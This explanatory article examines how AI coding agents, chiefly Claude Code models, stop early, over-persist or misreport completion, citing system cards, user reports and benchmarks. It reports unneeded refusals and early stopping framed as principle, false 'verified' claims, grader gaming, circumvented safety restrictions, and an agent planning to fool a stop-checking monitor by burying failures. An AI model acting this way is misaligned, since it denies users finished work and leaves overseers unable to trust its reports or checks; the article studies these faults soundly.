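Benchmarks didn't resolve the dispute either. An independent daily tracker of Claude Code's scores showed no problem at the time, and in Anthropic's tests, medium effort had been only slightly less capable than high. The instruction to write short responses passed several weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop. Such an instruction could plausibly turn honest partial reports into misleading ones, because a shorter final message leaves less room to list what the agent hasn't done, though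 Anthropic doesn't report such an effect.

Many users suspected that Anthropic had quietly reduced the agent's thinking to save money. The team's usage in March would have cost $42,121 at pay-per-use prices, while its subscription cost $400. That gap gives Anthropic a motive but isn't evidence of what it did, and Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models. Laurenzo asked the company to show users how many thinking tokens each request uses. With that number, outsiders could at least tell whether a model was thinking less or was thinking as much as before and quitting anyway.

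### Telling the user to go to bed

Several people in the Hacker News thread said Claude kept suggesting that it was late and that they should stop for the night, in one case at 2 p.m. on a Thursday.

Early stopping continued after the April repairs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated May 28, summarizes feedback from people inside and outside the company who tried the model before release. One theme is "excessive hesitation and early stopping", often as unnecessary follow-up questions. The model also sometimes told the user to go to bed, which Anthropic calls a strange recurring issue.

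This is some of the better evidence that part of the early stopping comes from the model. By late May, Anthropic had reversed the changes it blamed in April and released two new versions of Opus, but testers still ran into a habit that users had described under Opus 4.6. This also casts some doubt on the claim that each release hands back less often, but doesn't contradict it, because Anthropic gives no count and the habit could have become much rarer. Anthropic also notes that some of the feedback doesn't match its own measurements of related behavior, but doesn't specify which.

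Anthropic then had another model, Claude Mythos Preview, compare a draft of the assessment with the company's internal discussions. The review identified a pattern prominent in those discussions, in which Opus 4.8 stopped early and presented this as a limit it had set on principle. It also cited evidence from inside Opus 4.8's network "suggesting awareness of the shortcut". Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable. The review is one model's summary of staff conversations, so it shows that employees discussed the pattern but doesn't show how often it happened.

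*The More Honest AI Gets, the More Hidden Its Laziness*, a commentary on the card, argues that the model knows it is making excuses, treating as a finding what the card only suggests. Its extracts from real sessions are more useful. In one, the agent spent three days supposedly watching a project's automated checks. It kept reporting that it was on watch after the helper doing the watching had stopped, and the user noticed failures first. In another, the user wanted to run a scan and then check the billing figures it produced. The agent said it was done when the scan finished, and the user had to remind it about the billing.

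Against these cases stand some of the most favorable measurements that any developer has published on this subject. They come from short tests of diligence:

- In a test of whether the model traces a value through misleading code or just guesses, Opus 4.7 got it wrong 25% of the time and Opus 4.8 never did.
- In another, the model receives the record of a coding session with hidden failures and has to summarize it. Opus 4.8 left the failures out 3.7% of the time. Anthropic describes this as a drop of roughly five times from Mythos Preview and nearly 17 times from Sonnet 4.6. (The commentary puts Mythos Preview at 27.6%, which would make the first drop more than sevenfold.)

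The comparison with Opus 4.7, the previous model of the same size, supports what the developers say about a related problem, careless or misleading reports. Neither test gives the agent a long task that it could quit early. Anthropic calls them "toy" evaluations and warns that they are less predictive of long contexts, where it thinks Claude is most likely to fail in these ways.

The card also gives some support to Fu's account of agents that declare a task done once a few easy tests pass. Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts and found that in roughly 0.1% of episodes, Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task, such as choosing what to submit by guessing what a hidden test would catch. That figure covers only the cases in which the model wrote down what it was doing. Analysis of the network's internals suggested similar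 unwritten reasoning in a small but "nonnegligible" share of episodes.

### Sixteen false reports in 886 sessions

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the model's system card, describes how the company reviewed 886 sessions in which its staff had used a near-final version in Claude Code. Claude screened the sessions twice, first for problems that looked fixable and then for mistakes a competent employee wouldn't make. Staff then sorted the results by hand into six patterns.

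| Pattern | Cases | Per 100 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Stating a guess as fact | 41 | 4.6 |
| Claiming that work was done or verified when it wasn't | 16 | 1.8 |
| Getting around a safety restriction | 9 | 1.0 |
| Ignoring explicit instructions | 4 | 0.5 |
| Inventing details it never observed | 3 | 0.3 |
| Repeating a mistake after a correction | Not given | Not given |

The second row concerns false completion reports. In one case, the agent edited a workflow for revenue reports, ran several offline checks and told the user that it had verified the change "end-to-end". It had never run the workflow, which failed as soon as the user tried it. At a rate of 1.8 per 100 sessions, an occasional user would rarely meet this fault, but a team with as many sessions as AMD's, about 110 a day, would meet it about twice a day.

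Sixteen is probably an undercount. Anthropic also published four sessions that scored near the median, as examples of ordinary work. In one of them, the agent said that night's test run had verified its code, although it had changed the code after the run. If sessions near the median contain claims like that, the screening must have missed milder cases.

Early stopping isn't one of the six patterns. The screening gives the simpler explanation, since few colleagues would be concerned by a needless "shall I continue?", but Mythos 5 might also have rarely quit on Anthropic's staff. The judge was also a Claude model, as in Anthropic's usage study. The sixteen false reports can't be compared with the Opus 4.8 testers' complaints to show that one model quits less than the other, because Anthropic looked for different things in each case.

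### Hooks that refuse the stop

Some users now force the agent to be thorough instead of asking it to. In *Hooks That Stop the Agent From Claiming "Done"* (2026), Simon Martinelli, a software consultant, writes that every developer who uses an agent has at least once read that all tests pass and then found that the tests never ran. He argues that a written rule that the agent must run the tests "is a wish" while a failing build "is a fact". He sells training in this kind of development, and "every developer" is his impression. But his post is from October 2026, so the complaint persisted several model generations after AMD made it.

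knowledge-space provides a script of this kind. Whenever the agent tries to end its turn, the script runs the project's tests. If any fail, it refuses the stop and hands the agent the test output. The guide presents this as making it impossible to claim "done" while tests fail, but the code is more lenient. Its first lines let the agent go if a hook has already sent it back once, because otherwise a test that can't pass would trap it in an endless loop. An agent that changes nothing and simply tries again can therefore stop on its second attempt.

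A user in *Tell HN* describes a hook that blocked the agent from stopping if it had changed code without running tests. The user writes that the hook worked perfectly until Claude 4.7, which routinely ignored it. This is one person's account of a newer model behaving worse than its predecessors. An exit like the one in knowledge-space's script could also explain the behavior, as could a change in how Claude Code handles hooks.

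Phrase-based hooks like AMD's can also record fewer hits because the agent has changed its wording. According to knowledge-space, an agent that can't write "pre-existing" writes that the fault belongs in a separate refactor, and if the user blocks that phrase, it defers the fault to a future session.

(knowledge-space also suggests that AMD's 173 hits came partly from Opus 4.7, which follows instructions more literally and so leaves faults alone unless the user mentions them. This can't be right for March, since Opus 4.7 came out in April. The design choice could still produce such complaints about the newer model.)

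The Opus 4.8 card describes an internal session in which a second model read the last 400 KB of the transcript each time the agent tried to stop, and sent it back to work if it saw signs of failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script that did this and concluded that some of the failing tests didn't reflect the quality of its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to print enough clean output to push the old failures out of the 400 KB. The agent may have been right about the tests, but it tried to stop by deceiving the second model when it could have explained its objection. A user who saw only the ending would have counted the task as finished. Anthropic reports that attempts to get around such graders are very rare.

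Like automatic "continue" prompts, hooks also lengthen turns in the usage data without any change in the model.

### Who complains and who praises

Complaints grow with the number of users. If one daily user in 10,000 posts a complaint, 4 million users produce 400 a day and 11.3 million produce 1,130. At that rate, there would have been nearly three times as many complaints in the spring of 2026 as in January, even if Claude had worked as before. Once a complaint attracts attention, other users recognize their own experience in it. One user in the Hacker News thread had thought he was losing his mind until he read AMD's list of phrases.

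The publication of AMD's analysis reflects selection bias. Thousands of teams use Claude Code, and their results vary as their projects change. Only teams whose agent did badly in March had a reason to spend days on their logs, so a single report of a sharp decline would turn up sooner or later even if the average user saw no change. However, Anthropic confirmed in its April post that something had gone wrong for many users at around that time.

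Praise is more heavily selected than complaints, because the developer chooses which customer statements appear in a release announcement. Some of the people who complained also went to the trouble of leaving. Fortune (2026) found power users who had canceled their subscriptions, and AMD's team moved to a competitor.

Praise and complaints also come at different times. Praise appears in launch week, when people try a new model on tasks the old one failed. Complaints build up over the following months, once users have moved on to harder work and expect more. Some people in the Hacker News thread took this as a sign that companies let a model decline before releasing the next. Others attributed it to rising expectations, noting that people had made the same complaint since GPT-4. Either way, anyone who compares launch-week praise for the new model with late complaints about the old one will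 see an improvement at every release.

Different kinds of early handback also produce complaints at different rates. A user notices every needless question but not every false completion report, so agents that asked fewer questions and falsely reported completion more often would probably attract fewer complaints, at least for a while.

For these reasons, complaints are a poor way to measure a rate, but they have a decent record of detecting faults. *The Claude Code Nerf* counts the spring of 2026 as the fifth wave of complaints in eight months that Claude had got worse, and reports that Anthropic eventually acknowledged a real fault in each of the earlier ones. In April, Anthropic said users' feedback had allowed it to find the problems that its own evaluations had at first failed to reproduce.

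Comparing models from user complaints would require either asking a random sample of users the same questions about two successive versions, or having many more teams count stops in their own logs, as AMD's did. Claude Code stores those logs on the user's machine, so any user could do the counting. But it deletes them after a few weeks by default, so most users who suspect that a new model quits more often than the last have already lost the sessions they would need to check. The AMD team had kept copies, which is the only reason noxa could look back to January.

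## When fewer handbacks are not an improvement

Suppose a team counts the times its agent hands back unfinished work and finds fewer after an upgrade. Three changes could produce that drop. The agent may quit less often on work it could have finished, which is what developers mean when they say newer agents quit less. It may now guess instead of asking questions it needs to ask. Or it may keep working after the evidence shows that only a human can restore progress, which is over-persistence.

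Take 100 tasks, of which 80 need no human input and 20 need something only a human can supply.

| Agent | Early handbacks (of 80) | Needed handbacks (of 20) | Guessed instead (of 20) | Worked until the budget ran out (of 20) | All unfinished handbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 38 |
| Successor that quits less | 10 | 18 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
| Successor that guesses more | 20 | 8 | 11 | 1 | 28 |
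| Successor that over-persists | 20 | 8 | 1 | 11 | 28 |

Each successor hands back unfinished work 28 times instead of 38, but only the one that quits less has improved. The one that persists too long would probably have the longest runs. The one that guesses would add to the false completion reports that are already common in benchmarks.

### Questions the agent needed to ask

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how often agents notice that they need an answer from a person. They took 300 programming and database tasks and removed, made vague or contradicted three to five essential pieces of information in each. The agent could ask a simulated human for the correct information. Auditors checked that an agent couldn't find or guess it, so an agent that never asked would hand back least often but fail nearly every task.

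The researchers score both sides of the problem. Recall is the share of the gaps that the agent asked about, and precision is the share of its questions that concerned a real gap. The combined score, Ask-F1, is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores 14.5%. The table gives the results on the database tasks, where a task counts as solved if any of a model's three attempts passed.

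| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

GPT-5.4 came out a month after GPT-5.3-Codex. It asked about more of the gaps with almost the same precision, and it solved three times as many tasks. A log that counted questions as handbacks would record this as a decline. (On the programming tasks the two models were about equally poor, and neither solved more than 2%.)

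These tasks have unusually many gaps, so the results are weak evidence of how many questions an agent should ask in ordinary work. Many real gaps have an obvious default, like the file format for the export button. Anthropic's data gives reasons for Claude Code's stops, mostly choices and requests for information, but those reasons don't show how many of the questions had an obvious default.

### Working after the evidence is in

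ImpasseBench, a benchmark that Chen, Zhao and colleagues introduced in October 2026, measures over-persistence directly. The researchers planted twelve kinds of blocker in 102 repair tasks from ten Python projects. Eight models attempted the tasks with and without a tool for asking a human for help, for a total of 19,371 runs of up to 80 steps each.

| Group of blockers | Number | Example | Right response |
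|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent barriers | 6 | The agent may not write to the source folder | Check for a way to recover, then ask for help |
| Verification limits | 3 | The agent can't read the test files | Save the repair and report that it is untested |
| Temporary faults | 2 | The work environment refuses two calls, then recovers | Try again |
| Task mismatch | 1 | The reported bug is already gone | Report that there is nothing to fix |

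An agent would fail on the temporary faults if it asked for help at the first error, and on the persistent barriers if it never asked.

The hidden blocker cards set the step at which the agent has enough evidence. For most persistent barriers, the agent must have seen an expected failure and evidence of its cause. If a software package is missing, the agent must also have tried and failed to install it. If the work environment has stopped responding, the agent must have seen three failures in a row, because the temporary version of that fault produces the same error twice before it clears.

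Stopping at a persistent barrier before that step is a premature handoff, and continuing long after it is over-persistence. The researchers chose the exact thresholds, and a careful engineer might reasonably try a few more things, so going two or three steps over is at most a minor fault.

Most of the agents went much further than that. Without the tool, they gathered sufficient evidence in 98.6% of the runs with a persistent barrier, typically by about step 7 or 8. They then made 39 more tool calls on average and used up the whole budget in 33.5% of the runs. The budget wasn't tight, since 98.5% of the runs with no fault or a temporary one finished within it.

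In pairs where both runs gathered enough evidence, the tool for asking a human cut budget exhaustion from 34.0% to 6.7%. Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by marking the repair as unverified, but the tool and its instructions made it explicit that an unfinished task was an acceptable outcome.

This improvement would look like a setback if measured by handback rate, because the share of persistent-barrier runs that the agents ended themselves rose from 66.5% without the tool to 93.4% with it.

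| Model | Stopped by the limit, without the tool | Stopped by the limit, with the tool | Calls after sufficient evidence, without the tool | Premature handoffs on a temporary fault, with the tool (of 102 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | 56 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | 60 | 0 |
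| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | 66 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | 68 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | 15 | 0 |

Ranking models by fewest handbacks on these tasks would put Haiku 4.5 first and GPT-5.6 Sol near the bottom, but Sol repaired 71.6% of the tasks that had no blocker, compared with 59.8% for Haiku.

The tool also led to ten premature handoffs, nine of them by GPT-5.6 Terra. In each, the environment had rejected two calls and was about to recover, but the agent asked for help and submitted no repair. Terra's success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. In 24 runs by Terra and Kimi, the fault first appeared when the agent tried to edit a file. Ten of those runs were the premature handoffs, and in the other 14 the agent kept working and passed the hidden tests eight times. These numbers are small, but they show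 that an unneeded request for help can end a run that might have succeeded.

Qwen3-Coder 30B rarely asked for help even with the tool, so the researchers changed the harness to remind it of the evidence it had collected. On a separate set of tasks with persistent barriers, it then asked for help in 42.5% of runs, up from 16.3%. After each request, a script removed the blocker and the agent continued. Final repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%, so more handbacks led to more finished work here, although most colleagues would take longer than a script to respond.

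An automated judge found that 74.1% of the requests gave the recipient enough information to act on. Most of the others named the fault but left out what the agent had already repaired or tested.

Some blocked agents also tried unsafe workarounds, always after they had enough evidence to stop. They did this much less often when they had the tool.

Prompting an agent to continue can make it less likely to stop when it should. In *Unfinished-Bench*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave 12 open models office tasks that an agent could complete only by breaking a written rule, so the right choice was to stop and report. The researchers then told the agents to see the task through and had the harness prompt them up to six times when they stopped. The median run nearly doubled, from 22 tool calls to 41, and the share of runs that broke the rule rose from 32.2% to 43.6%. When the user stated the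 rule in the request, that share was only 8.5%, even with the extra prompting. In a smaller study of four models, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026), the same team found that similar prompting doubled the rate of rule-breaking, from 29.2% to 58.3%.

### What a check-in costs and saves

If both too many and too few handbacks do harm, the right number depends on how much harm each does. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026; preprint October 2025) worked out that number for an agent that does a task in several steps and can pause to let the user check its work.

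The model is based on how people supervised agents. The user looks at the result. If it is wrong, the user goes back through the steps since the last check to find the first mistake and tells the agent how to fix it, and the agent redoes everything from that step onward. Frequent checks waste the user's time when nothing is wrong, but rare checks let an early mistake spoil many later steps.

For evenly spaced checks, the expected time *E*(*L*) spent on checking and repairing a stretch of *L* steps is

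*E*(*L*) = *c* + Σ *p*^(*m*−1) (1 − *p*) [*dm* + *r*(*L* − *m* + 1) + *E*(*L* − *m* + 1)]

where the sum runs over *m* from 1 to *L*. Here *c* is the time one check takes, *d* is the time to inspect one past step, *r* is the time the agent needs to redo a step, and *p* is the chance that a step is right. The position of the first mistake is *m*, and *p*^(*m*−1) (1 − *p*) is the probability that it falls there. The last term is needed because the redone steps can go wrong too. The formula leaves out the agent's first pass and the time the user takes to explain a correction, which are about the same however often the user checks.

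Zhou and colleagues use *c* = 10 seconds, *d* = 3, *r* = 10 and *p* = 0.91 for an image-editing agent. For a single step the formula gives *E*(1) = 10 + 0.09 × (3 + 10 + *E*(1)), or about 12.3 seconds. The table shows the results for a 12-step task, with a more reliable agent for comparison.

| User checks after | 91% of steps right | 99% of steps right |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 147 s | 123 s |
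| Every 2nd step | 95 s | 64 s |
| Every 4th step | 80 s | 35 s |
| Every 6th step | 84 s | 27 s |
| The last step only | 116 s | 21 s |

At 91% reliability, the whole task goes right only 32% of the time, and undetected errors waste enough time that three checks are best. At 99%, one check at the end is best. Suppose a new model checks in once where its predecessor checked in three times. The number of check-ins falls by the same amount whether or not reliability has improved, but the user saves 59 seconds if it has risen to 99% and loses 36 seconds if it is still 91%.

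The model also shows a weakness in the definition of early handback. An agent that pauses after step 4 to have its work checked could have continued, so the pause counts as early unless the user asked for a checkpoint, even though it saves time at 91% reliability. Users who know roughly how reliable the agent is can avoid this conflict by asking for checkpoints at the start.

In a test with 48 people who supervised simulated agents, checks placed by the model cut the average time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early but added 4.5% when it came late.

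In the model, lost time is the only harm and a check always finds the mistake. Neither is always true. Extra time can't undo an email sent to the wrong person, so the researchers suggest compulsory checks before high-stakes actions. Participants also missed an error in five of 40 pilot sessions. A check interrupts the user without any benefit if they click "continue" without looking.

The same reasoning applies to questions. An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the harm of interrupting. If a guessed file format is wrong one time in five and takes a minute to change, guessing wastes 12 seconds on average, so the agent shouldn't interrupt anyone. If the same one-in-five mistake would waste two hours of work, guessing wastes 24 minutes on average, and a short question is worth asking. People seem to reason this way too. In an experiment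 reported in *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants asked more when they were unsure and when mistakes had worse consequences.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that makes this comparison before each question. It satisfied users' preferences 56–59% of the time, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many. It also did slightly better than an agent that always asked. A drop in questions can therefore be progress, but showing that requires reporting the results as well. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) combines the two in a single number, the task reward minus a weighted penalty for using the user's attention.

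### Asking when unsure or getting on with it

Developers have good reason to want agents to ask questions, because some information exists only in the user's head, and a wrong guess usually surfaces late, after the agent has built on it. Anthropic's guidelines tell Claude to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity", but they also warn that being unhelpful is never automatically safe, so they don't endorse asking about everything. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a mid-sized model in training for good questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. The improvement carried over between programming and database work, so the model probably learned something general about recognizing missing information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains assistants to ask within the amount of effort that users choose to spend.

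Users who want finished work have a strong argument too. Someone who starts a job at midnight and finds a question in the morning has lost a night of work, even if the question was sensible. One participant in the pilot study by Zhou and colleagues said that if they had to check every step, "I'd rather do it myself". Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels* describes goal modes in Codex and Claude Code, in which the agent keeps planning, acting and testing until it meets a stated condition. In these modes, evidence such as passing tests largely replaces the user's own checks. In a 2025 prompting guide, OpenAI advised developers to tell the model to keep going until it had resolved the request, and credited that reminder and others with a gain of close to 20% on its internal coding benchmark.

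Sometimes the harness, rather than the user, determines whether an agent stops to ask. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco complains that Claude Code kept going in directions nobody had approved. When Milco asked why, the agent quoted a passage from its instructions saying that the user wasn't watching and that asking "will block the work". The agent may not have quoted it exactly, but if the quotation is close, a paragraph in a prompt may have stopped Claude Code from asking some questions it needed to ask. A prompt can also make an agent choose its questions more carefully. In *LHAW* (2026), each question Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked improved the result more when the prompt described the user as a busy executive.

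Both sides are partly right, and their relative weight depends on the job. An agent working overnight on files that are easy to restore should guess, write down its guesses and leave blocked items until the end. An agent that is about to pay for something should wait for an answer. Much of the annoyance on both sides comes from agents that do neither well, for example by pausing over a trivial choice and then making an important one without asking.

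### The two error rates to report together

A developer who wants to show that a new model hands back less often, and that this is an improvement, would have to publish two rates for the same tasks and harness:

- **Early handback rate:** early handbacks as a share of the runs that the agent could have finished without help.
- **Missed handback rate:** runs in which the agent guessed or carried on, as a share of the runs in which only a human could supply what was missing.

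In the example of 100 tasks, the older model has an early handback rate of 25% (20 of 80) and a missed handback rate of 10% (2 of 20). The successor that quits less has rates of 12.5% and 10%. The successors that guess or over-persist each have rates of 25% and 60%. These rates make their fault obvious, although all three successors have the same total number of handbacks.

An agent can reduce its early handbacks to zero by never stopping to ask, and its missed necessary handbacks to zero by always stopping immediately. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps either strategy from scoring well by pairing tasks that differ in one detail. The agent should complete one task and refuse or ask in the other, and it scores only if it gets both right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25%. Of 17 models tested on 263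 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of the ability to solve tasks, so a more capable model won't necessarily be better at holding back.

A single paired score doesn't show which way a model errs, so the two rates are still worth publishing separately. A handback can also come too late. In one of the *AgentAbstain* examples, a user asks an agent to cancel a flight and book a seat on the next one. Agents canceled first, found no suitable seat, and only then stopped to report the problem. A log would record a proper handback with an honest explanation, but the traveler no longer has a flight, so this should count as a missed handback.
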